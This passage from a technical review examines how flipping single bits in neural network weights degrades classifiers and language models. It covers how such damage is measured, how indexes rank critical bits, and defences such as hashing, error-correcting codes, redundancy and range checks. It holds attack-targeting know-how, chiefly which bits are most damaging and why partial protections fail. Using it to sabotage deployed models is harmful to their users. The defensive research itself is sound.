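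Direct measurement is slow because every bit needs its own run over the test examples. *Terminal Brain Damage* estimated that a complete test of a VGG-16 image classifier, with 138 million FP32 weights, would take 942 days on a computing cluster. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has about 29 times as many bits and runs far more slowly. Even partial tests are slow. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example of a single fault-simulation task on a smaller VGG network that takes 3.2 million runs.

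### What exhaustive testing found in 2019

*Terminal Brain Damage* studied 19 image classifiers with FP32 weights and tested every bit of several small ones. It counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits caused a relative accuracy drop above 0.1. For the larger networks, it tested only some of the bits and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images.

| Networks | Weights in each | Bits tested | Vulnerable weights |
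|---|---|---|---|
| 8 classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) | 21,840 to 85,670 | All 32 | 45 to 51%, and 99% in one |
| 6 CIFAR-10 classifiers | 0.2 to 14.7 million | Exponent bits | 41 to 47% |
| 5 ImageNet classifiers | 26 to 138 million | Top exponent bit of 20,000 random weights | 41 to 49% |

The paper reports that 40 to 50 per cent of weights are vulnerable, but the share of bits that are harmful to flip is much smaller. In LeNet-5, a digit classifier, 28,879 weights were vulnerable and 28,902 flips were harmful, so nearly every vulnerable weight had exactly one dangerous bit, and about one in 68 of the network's bits was dangerous.

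The dangerous bit was usually the top exponent bit. The paper counted harmful flips by direction in five networks, and all 1.56 million went from 0 to 1.

About half the weights were vulnerable because about half were positive. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive weight usually sends a huge positive number through the next ReLU to the rest of the network. If the weight is negative, the result is usually a huge negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. The network then loses one unit, which it can often tolerate. In one digit classifier, replacing the ReLUs with units that let part of a negative input through raised the vulnerable share from 50 to 99 per cent. Capping the units' outputs at 6 reduced it to 1.4 per cent.

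Indexes such as |w| and |g·w| don't depend on the sign of a weight. They give weights of 0.02 and −0.02 the same score if their gradients are equal in size, although in a ReLU network only the positive weight may be dangerous.

The proportion of one half does not hold for every network. From random trials on a small digit classifier, Levy and colleagues estimated that flipping the top exponent bit could collapse the network for only 1 to 4 per cent of its weights. A stricter threshold explains little of the gap, because 40 per cent of the weights in LeNet-5 could cause a drop above 0.5. Differences in network design, or in how the experiments counted infinite and undefined outputs, might explain more.

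### Why later work found damaging sign flips

The same study found that sign flips did little. It reports harmful flips by direction for three networks that classify digits, and none of those flips went from 1 to 0, so these networks never lost more than a tenth of their accuracy when a negative weight was made positive. Yet Galil and colleagues ruined large image classifiers with one or two chosen sign flips.

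The threshold does not explain the disagreement. When Galil and colleagues reversed the sign of the top-ranked weight in each of 48 classifiers, the relative accuracy drop was at least 0.1 in 28 of them, so most of these flips would also have counted as harmful under the 2019 threshold.

The choice of networks explains part of it. *Terminal Brain Damage* tested sign bits only in its digit classifiers, which are tiny and have an easy task. It did not test them in ImageNet classifiers, the kind of network in which Galil and colleagues found the damaging flips. Galil and colleagues write that the paper excluded sign bits, but that is true only of its larger networks.

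How the weights were selected probably explains more. Suppose one weight in 100,000 has a critical sign bit. A network with 25 million weights then has 250 of them, but a random sample of 20,000 weights has only an 18 per cent chance of including any. If the 2019 study had tested signs in its ImageNet samples, it would probably have reported that none were vulnerable. A method that searches for the worst weights could still find one of the 250. Nearly all sign flips can therefore be harmless even if a few are disastrous.

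*MRFI* (2023), which describes a fault-injection tool, found that, on average, errors in the sign bit of FP16 numbers did less harm to a VGG-11 classifier than errors in the high exponent bits, but more than errors in the low exponent and mantissa bits.

*Terminal Brain Damage* also tested every bit of an 8-bit LeNet-5 and found no vulnerable weights. No single flip passes the 0.1 threshold, so that threshold can't be used to test an index on this network. The test would need a finer measure, such as the change in loss.

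### Estimating damage rates from a sample

Testing a random sample of bits is enough to estimate what proportion of them are harmful. If the true proportion is p, the number of tests needed to estimate it within a margin E is about

n = z²p(1 − p)/E²

where z depends on the confidence required and is 2.58 for 99 per cent. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so 16,600 tests are always enough for a margin of one percentage point. The size of the network hardly matters. This is why 20,000 weights were a sufficient sample for a classifier with 138 million.

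Random sampling rarely finds critical bits when they are rare. If one bit in a million is critical, 16,600 random tests have less than a 2 per cent chance of hitting one.

The total also grows quickly if an experimenter wants a separate rate for each bit position in each layer. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) reduce it by taking the stored values into account. In one layer of ResNet8, a small image classifier, they made 65,536 injections at each of two bit positions. Flipping the same bit had no visible effect on accuracy for some values and reduced it sharply for others. They made these injections in activations, but report that weights behave the same way.

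This happens because one of the two positions was an exponent bit. Flipping that bit divides a number by 65,536 if the bit is 1 and multiplies it by 65,536 if the bit is 0. The flip turns 1.5, where the bit is 1, into about 0.00002, and 3, where the bit is 0, into 196,608. An average over all the values in the layer mixes these two cases.

Their method works as follows:

1. Record how often each value occurs in a layer.
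2. For each bit position, divide the range of values into intervals within which a flip changes the value by a similar amount. A regression tree, which repeatedly splits a range where the outcome changes most, finds the boundaries. This step does not run the network.
3. Give each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the logarithm of |δ| compared with the largest normal value in the layer.
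4. Choose the number of injections for each interval in proportion to W√(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of the layer's values that fall in the interval.
5. Inject the faults, measure how often the network's answer changes in each interval, and average these failure rates using the shares W.

Suppose 90 per cent of a layer's weights lie in an interval with r = 0.01, and the other 10 per cent in one with r = 0.5. Uniform sampling would assign 90 per cent of the tests to the first interval. The formula in step 4 assigns 64 per cent to the first and 36 per cent to the second, where the outcome is harder to predict. If the measured failure rates are 0.02 and 0.4, the layer's failure rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058.

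The risk score r is itself a vulnerability index that uses δ but no gradient. Its errors do less harm here than in a ranking because the final estimate comes from measured failures, so a poor score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A poor score can still make the stated margin of error too small, since the total number of injections also depends on r. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings of the score on ResNet8, and 60 kept every estimate within one percentage point of the true rate. Most of the other 28 made r jump abruptly from near 0 to near 1.

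The table compares the number of injections into weights with that of an earlier sampling method, which had the same target of a one-percentage-point margin of error at 99 per cent confidence.

| Network | Earlier method | TreeFI | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, all layers | 753,050 | 79,426 | 14.6 hours reduced to 1.5 |
| RepVGG-A0, 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 62,063 | 34.5 hours reduced to 1.9 |
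| DeiT-Tiny, 6 layers | 310,446 | 48,465 | 100.9 hours reduced to 15.8 |

The average reduction was 11-fold for weights and 45-fold for activations, whose values vary more. The evidence that the estimates are accurate is strongest for ResNet8's activations, where Bires and colleagues compared them with an exhaustive test of 9.4 million faults. For weights, they compared TreeFI only with two earlier sampling methods. The estimates differed by less than 0.05 percentage points on average, but all three methods could share an error.

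TreeFI gives a failure rate for each bit position in each layer but does not identify which weights cause the failures, so it cannot replace an index.

### Drawing likely faults more often

Sampling can also find harmful bits. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses importance sampling, which draws faults at random but gives some a higher chance than others. A weight's chance depends on the gradient of its layer's output, summed over many inputs. Each bit's chance within the weight depends on the slope of the FP32 formula with respect to that bit, treating the bit as continuous, much as in the method of Levy and colleagues.

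Precision here is the share of injected faults that reduced accuracy by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 per cent. It reached 59.4 per cent within the first 100 faults. In the best case, it was 15 times as high as with uniform random sampling.

Much of that gain may come simply from flipping the top exponent bit more often. Its slope is 89 times the weight, and the slopes of all 32 bits add up to about 180 times the weight, so this rule should select that bit about half the time. That is about 16 times as often as under uniform sampling, which selects it once in 32 draws, and the ratio is close to the best improvement in precision.

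One of their comparisons supports this explanation. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the rule for choosing bits lowered precision more than choosing the weights at random did. But the explanation doesn't fit their results for VGG-11, where a rule that made each bit twice as likely to be chosen as the bit below it did better than the gradient rule, although it chooses the top exponent bit only a quarter of the time and the sign bit half the time.

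Colucci and colleagues also say that the method will find every harmful fault, a recall of 100 per cent, if it runs long enough. This is true only if every bit has some chance of being selected, and the bits of a weight with a gradient of exactly zero have none. Mixing in some uniform random draws, which the method allows, would solve this in principle, but their experiments tested about 10,000 faults a day. At that rate, testing the roughly 360 million bits of a ResNet-18 would take about a century.

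### Sensitivity entropy

Accuracy is a coarse measure of damage, because it changes only when an answer does. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, instead compare the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next token before and after a flip. They define the sensitivity entropy of bit i as

SE(i) = E[ Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y)/P(y)) ]

where P(y) is the original probability of token y, P′(y) is its probability after the flip, and E is an average over inputs. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard form of the divergence measure described earlier.

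Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If a flip changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.31, although the model still prefers the same token. If the flip changes them to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. Computing the divergence doesn't require correct answers, which is convenient for open-ended text. But without them, it can't distinguish harm from improvement, so a flip that corrected a mistake would also get a high value.

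Sensitivity entropy measures the result of fault injection rather than predicting it, because computing P′ requires running the altered model. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that doing this for every bit is impractical and propose a sampling formula. But the formula samples inputs, so it reduces the computation needed to test each bit without reducing the number of bits to test.

They also give a version that subtracts a multiple of the original model's average uncertainty, meant to penalise bits that mainly affect inputs the model was already unsure about. As written, the subtracted amount is the same for every bit, so it can't change the ranking.

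#### Filtering by gradient

Yan and colleagues select bits with high sensitivity entropy, then discard those with small gradients. They do this because they observed that flipping a bit with a small gradient rarely changes the meaning of the output, even when the bit's estimated sensitivity is high.

The inactive ReLU example showed that a weight with zero gradient can have one disastrous bit. This doesn't contradict the observation, which is about what usually happens. The observation is also more plausible in the quantized language models that Yan and colleagues studied. Most such models use smooth activation functions, so exact zeros are less common, and integer weights limit the size of δ.

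In FP32 networks, however, *Terminal Brain Damage* provides a strong counterexample. In its digit classifier with 99 per cent vulnerable weights, only 180 of the 21,843 weights were safe. A filter that discarded the tenth of the weights with the smallest gradients would therefore have discarded about 2,000 vulnerable ones, or about 92 per cent of that tenth, even if it included all 180 safe weights. The paper defined vulnerability by a loss of accuracy, not a change of meaning, but a classifier that gives more wrong answers has certainly changed its output.

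"Rarely" is also a weak guarantee when there are billions of bits. If an experimenter tested 10,000 low-gradient bits and found none harmful, the true proportion of harmful bits could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That would allow for 300,000 harmful bits among a billion discarded ones. The filter is a reasonable way to shorten a search, but it does not show that the discarded bits are safe.

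### Three tests of an index

Once the damage from at least some flips is known, there are three common ways to judge an index against it.

**Rank correlation** compares the index's ordering of all the bits with their ordering by measured damage. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of bits and d is the difference between a bit's positions in the two orderings.

**The share of critical bits in the top k** is the index's precision among the k highest-ranked bits. It depends on what counts as critical.

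**The number of flips needed for failure** is how many top-ranked bits one must flip before the network stops working. Some studies instead fix the number of flips and report the drop in accuracy.

The table lists ten weights, each with one candidate flip, and their rankings under two invented indexes. A flip is critical if the relative accuracy drop is above 0.8, and the network has failed if the drop is above 0.9.

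| Weight | Drop after its flip | Position in index 1 | Position in index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.90 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| D | 0.30 | 8 | 1 |
| E | 0.20 | 7 | 2 |
| F | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 0.05 | 5 | 7 |
| H | 0.03 | 4 | 8 |
| I | 0.01 | 3 | 9 |
| J | 0.00 | 2 | 10 |

Index 1 gets a perfect score on the number of flips because flipping its top-ranked weight makes the network fail. But it ranks the other nine weights in the reverse of the correct order. The squared rank differences add up to 240, so the rank correlation is 1 − 1,440/990 = −0.45. Only one of its top three flips is critical, and it puts B and C, the next most damaging, at the bottom.

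Index 2 has a rank correlation of 0.82, but it would take three flips in its ranked order to make the network fail, assuming D and E together do no more damage than the sum of what each does alone. Its top three also contain only one critical flip. So two indexes can tie on one test while each clearly beats the other on one of the remaining two.

Rank correlation over all bits mainly measures how well the index orders harmless bits, because most bits do almost no damage. Suppose 100 bits out of a million are critical. An index that ranked those 100 first in the right order and all the others in random order would be very useful, but its rank correlation would be only about 0.0003.

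The number of flips is the easiest result to obtain and the most common. Yao and colleagues say they aim to find the fewest bits that have to change, so this count is their natural measure.

| Work | Main test of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues, small quantized networks | Rank correlation, and how quickly the ranking finds the worst bits |
| Molchanov and colleagues, pruning | Rank correlation, for whole filters |
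| Colucci and colleagues | Share of critical faults among those drawn |
| Guo and colleagues | Number of critical flips in the top 100, and flips needed for failure |
| Rakin, Yao, Almalky and their colleagues | Flips needed for failure |
| Galil and colleagues, Levy and colleagues | Accuracy drop after a given number of flips |

*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) uses a variant of the last test. It scores weights by tracing the network's output back to the weights that contributed to it. At the same rate of bit errors, flips in the highest-scoring weights reduced the accuracy of two image classifiers more than flips in the largest weights or in randomly chosen ones. This result does not show that the scores rank the remaining weights correctly.

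The flip count is even harder to interpret if the search could have corrected a poor ranking. *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023) shows this problem in quantization, where the goal was to find layers that could use fewer bits per weight without much loss of accuracy. A search that tried the layers one at a time and measured each result did about as well in random order as in the order given by a Hessian score. A faster search that relied on the Hessian order to skip most of the measurements did much worse. The first search's success was therefore almost no evidence that the score ranked the layers well.

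The second test takes only k fault injections, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of all critical bits that the top k contains. Recall matters most to someone who wants to protect those bits. On average, 32 of the 100 BF16 flips that Guo and colleagues shortlisted were critical. Suppose that one bit in a million is critical in the largest model they tested, which has about 237 billion bits. The model would have 237,000 critical bits, and a shortlist with 32 of them would contain about 0.01 per cent. Checking that assumed rate would require random fault injection. At about 8 seconds per flip, the speed of their tests on this model, a million random trials would take three months and find, on average, one critical bit.

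## Choosing which weights to protect

An attacker and a defender can use the same vulnerability index, but its errors hurt the defender more, because an attacker needs to find only one damaging bit, while a defender has to protect nearly all of them on a limited budget.

Suppose a network has 100 critical bits, and flipping any one of them is enough to ruin it. A defender protects 90 of them, which leaves ten that an attacker can use. The attacker has a much worse index than the defender, and its shortlist includes only 20 of the 100 critical bits. If the errors in the two indexes are unrelated, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of those 20 bits is unprotected. Even if the defender protects 99 of the critical bits, the chance is still 20 per cent.

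The attacker would do far less damage using the defender's index, because that index's top 20 bits would probably all be protected. A defence can therefore look complete when the attacker and defender in a test use the same index.

Partial protection is more effective against accidental flips. A random flip is equally likely to hit any of the critical bits, so protecting 90 of the 100 prevents 90 per cent of the collapses that single random flips would cause.

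Blocking the most critical bits may not stop an attack if many others can replace them. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* tested an idealised defender who knew which bits the attack ranked as most critical. Even when the defender blocked the top 50, 75 or 100, the attack's success rate was still above 90 per cent on every model.

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, had the same problem with an error-correcting code, which adds check bits that let a decoder find and repair errors. They measured each layer's sensitivity by flipping about 2 per cent of its bits, then protected the most sensitive layers, which held 10 per cent of the weights in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. After 500 flips chosen by Progressive Bit Search, the code repaired every error in those layers, but the flips in the other layers still reduced accuracy to 1.5 per cent.

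Across their ResNet tests, between 76 and 100 per cent of the flips landed on protected weights. Even at 95 per cent, 25 of the 500 flips would remain, and Rakin and colleagues needed only 13 to ruin a ResNet-18.

### Gradient rankings tested on gradient searches

*ObfusBFA* lists the weights with the largest |g| and moves them in memory. It does this by inserting dummy neurons with zero weights, or dummy layers that pass their input on unchanged. The network's output stays the same, but the weights stored after an insertion move to new addresses, so an attacker who planned flips using the original layout flips bits in the wrong weights. The method always makes insertions for the listed weights, and makes others elsewhere with a chosen probability.

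In five image classifiers, the 2019 gradient search reduced accuracy to between 0.1 and 20 per cent with 10 to 30 flips. The defence kept accuracy within three percentage points of its original value and lengthened inference on a ResNet-20 by 6.6 per cent. The paper also tested attackers who flipped a range of bits around each original address. Accuracy mostly stayed high, but one ResNet-32 lost between 8 and 9 points.

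Unlike the other attacks tested, the one in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* chooses bits by solving an optimisation problem. The defence cut its success rate from 100 per cent to below 3 per cent. But this is little evidence that the gradient list helps, because an inserted neuron moves every weight stored after it, whether or not the weight is on the list. Inserting the same number of neurons at random places would show how much the list adds.

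Ranking errors probably matter less for ObfusBFA than for a defence that protects only the listed weights, because ObfusBFA moves so many. It has a different weakness in floating-point models. Its dummy neurons shift the other weights by a whole number of weights, so a flip aimed at the top bit of one weight lands on the top bit of another. That flip is usually harmless in an 8-bit model, but in FP32 classifiers like those in *Terminal Brain Damage*, where nearly half the weights had a dangerous bit, it would often do as much damage as hitting the intended weight.

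In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) detect flips instead of preventing them. They score each weight by squaring the first-order estimate for a sign flip, which gives the same ranking by (g·w)² that Zhao and colleagues used. They score each layer by averaging its five highest weight scores. They chose five because the 2019 search flipped, on average, no more than about five bits in any one layer.

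The method then computes an 8-bit hash, a kind of checksum, for each of the highest-scoring layers. It recomputes the hashes while the network runs and raises an alarm if one has changed. A change to a single weight always changes the hash. If several weights change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that their effects on the hash cancel out.

The table gives the number of hashed layers needed to detect all 50 attacks on each 8-bit network.

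| Network | Layers | Average flips per attack | Hashed layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 11 | 90 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 |

The hashes and their lookup tables used at most 1.3 KB, and checking them took less than 1% of the inference time on a small GPU.

An attack counted as detected if any of its flips hit a hashed layer, so attacks with more flips were easier to detect. If each flip independently has a 50 per cent chance of landing in a hashed layer, an attack with one flip escapes half the time and an attack with eight flips escapes once in 256 attempts. To detect every individual flip, Javaheripi and Koushanfar had to hash seven layers of ResNet-18 and eight of ResNet-20.

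They also used the same search to design and test the layer score. They assume an attacker who knows which layers have hashes, but the standard search is not designed to avoid those layers. An attacker could search only the layers without hashes. This may not weaken the attack much, since Hector and colleagues did more damage to one network when they confined the search to its first layer.

The defender could avoid the ranking problem by hashing every layer. At 257 bytes per layer, MobileNetV2 would need about 14 KB of hashes, although checking them would take longer.

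### Ranking by relevance

*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* ranks weights by layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output. The technique divides the output among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input.

In the logistic unit from the earlier sections, the weight of 0.1 contributes 0.3 to z and the weight of 2 contributes 2, so their shares of the total, 2.3, are 13 and 87 per cent. This ranking is correct for floating-point sign flips, which reverse each contribution, but wrong for INT8 sign bits. Relevance, like the gradient, also misses flips that would switch on a ReLU. A ReLU that is off contributes nothing, so its incoming weights get a score of zero.

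The method keeps three copies of the top 1 per cent of weights and uses the majority value. A flip in one copy then has no effect, so an attacker has to flip the same bit in two copies.

On AlexNet, the paper reports an accuracy loss of at most 2 per cent with this protection. Accuracy fell below 30 per cent when the largest 1 per cent of weights were protected instead, and it was lower still when a random 1 per cent were protected. The three methods ranked in the same order on VGG16.

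The design of the test may explain much of this advantage. The paper's algorithm injects faults into the same top 1 per cent of weights that the relevance score selected. If the comparison used those faults for all three choices of weights to protect, the relevance score was certain to do best, because only its selection included every faulty weight.

The type of fault also suits the score. The algorithm flips the second-highest exponent bit of an FP32 weight, which in practice reduces the weight almost to zero. This removes nearly all of the weight's contribution to the output, which is what relevance measures. Flipping sign bits or top exponent bits instead could produce a different order.

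The paper's overhead test is fairer because it used random faults. It measured how much extra memory each ranking needed to keep the accuracy loss to 5 per cent.

| Weights with three copies | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200% | 200% |
| Largest | 21% | 16% |
| Most relevant | 1% | 1% |

Two extra copies of 1 per cent of the weights would add 2 per cent to the number of weights stored, so either the figure in the last row is too low or this test protected only 0.5 per cent of the weights. Random faults also seldom hit the rarest critical bits, so the test cannot measure how many of these bits the relevance score misses.

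### Flips chosen by a different index

Galil and colleagues used their magnitude ranking to choose which weights to protect, then tested this defence against the 2019 gradient search with up to ten flips. The table gives the relative accuracy drop.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
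| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

In ResNet-50, protecting just 250 weights removed more than half the damage. Ranking weights by size therefore covers many of the bits that a gradient search would choose. But the paper's text overstates the results. It states that 1 per cent protection nullified the attack on every model, but MobileNetV2 still lost 44 per cent of its accuracy. It also states that the smallest level of protection halved the damage to ResNet-18, when the reduction was about a third.

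The gradient search is only one alternative index. An attacker may also be able to search again among the unprotected bits, as Yao and colleagues did successfully with a VGG-16. But they excluded far fewer bits than a defence covering 1 per cent of the weights would, so their result does not show that such a defence would fail.

Galil and colleagues also reversed the signs of 100,000 random weights in 16 especially fragile classifiers. Protecting the largest 1 per cent of weights greatly reduced the damage, though it would block only about 1,000 of those flips. Protecting a random 20 per cent would block about 20,000 but hardly helped. The choice of weights therefore matters more than the number, at least for random sign flips.

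They suggest protecting the chosen sign bits with extra copies or an error-correcting code. Two extra copies of the sign bit for 1 per cent of the weights would enlarge an FP32 model by about 0.06 per cent. The software must also identify which weights have copies. A sign flip doesn't change a weight's magnitude, so the software could recompute the list of protected weights from the damaged model if no exponent or mantissa bits had changed.

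Rahaman and colleagues give the clearest example of an index that is a poor guide to which weights to protect. When they chose layers of a language model to protect by weight size, they never selected the small attention matrices that the attacks targeted, and the model collapsed as if it had no defence. When they ranked layers by the sum of |g·w| instead, they selected those matrices even when protecting only 10 per cent of the weights.

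Weight size worked much better for an attacker in the study by Das and colleagues, whose search found the same three critical bits without gradients. The comparison is loose, because that study used size to rank individual weights but measured each layer's sensitivity directly. Still, the contrast fits the example of 100 critical bits, since a ranking by size can find a few critical bits and miss the layers that a defender most needs to protect.

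With the gradient-based ranking, the code restored the original weights exactly after ten flips had reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 71 to 27 per cent. The code puts weights in groups of 12 and can correct up to 12 errors in each group. A sign flip causes one error per weight, so the decoder can reverse any number of sign flips in the protected layers.

The check bits replace low-order bits in less sensitive layers, so they need no extra memory, but the tests assume those layers stay undamaged. The success of |g·w| is also weaker evidence than the failure of weight size, because one of the two attacks in these tests, by Das and colleagues, uses gradients and weight size to choose its targets.

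Testing a defence against known flips has a similar limit. *Rotated Robustness* takes single flips that ruin an unprotected language model and counts how many bits an attacker would have to change to recreate their effect in the protected version. The paper acknowledges that this count is not a lower bound for other attacks, which might need fewer changes.

### Range checks

A range check covers every weight, so the defender doesn't have to rank them. Before deployment, the defender records the smallest and largest weight in each layer. Software later compares every weight with these limits and replaces any that fall outside them. A weight that passes the check cannot have changed by more than the width of the range. The check requires storing two numbers per layer and making two comparisons per weight.

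In floating point, this removes the most extreme perturbations. If all the weights in a layer are between −2 and 2, flipping the top exponent bit of any of them gives a value outside the layer's limits. The software has to check that each weight lies within the limits and accept it only if that check is true. If it instead rejects weights above the maximum or below the minimum, it will accept NaN, because every such comparison with NaN is false.

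The value used to replace a corrupted weight also matters. Suppose a flip turns a weight of 0.01 into 3×10^36. Replacing it with the upper limit of 1 leaves an error of 0.99, while replacing it with zero leaves an error of 0.01. Most trained weights are close to zero, so zero is usually the better choice.

Flips that leave the weight within the normal range pass the check. These include most sign flips and, if the range includes zero, every flip of an exponent bit from 1 to 0. The critical BF16 flips that Guo and colleagues found all left the weights within the range, so a check with the same limits would have accepted them.

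The range check can catch some sign flips in the largest weights. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, reversing the sign of 1.2 gives −1.2, which is outside the range. A check that compares only absolute values would miss this flip.

A range check catches very few bit flips in INT8 weights. The scale usually maps the largest weight to the edge of the integer range, so nearly every possible integer is within the limits.

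A range check can still help with the floating-point scales in an INT8 model. A defender can also keep three copies of every scale, without ranking them, because there are so few. In the earlier example of a layer with a million weights, two extra copies of the scale and zero-point would add about 0.001 per cent to the memory.
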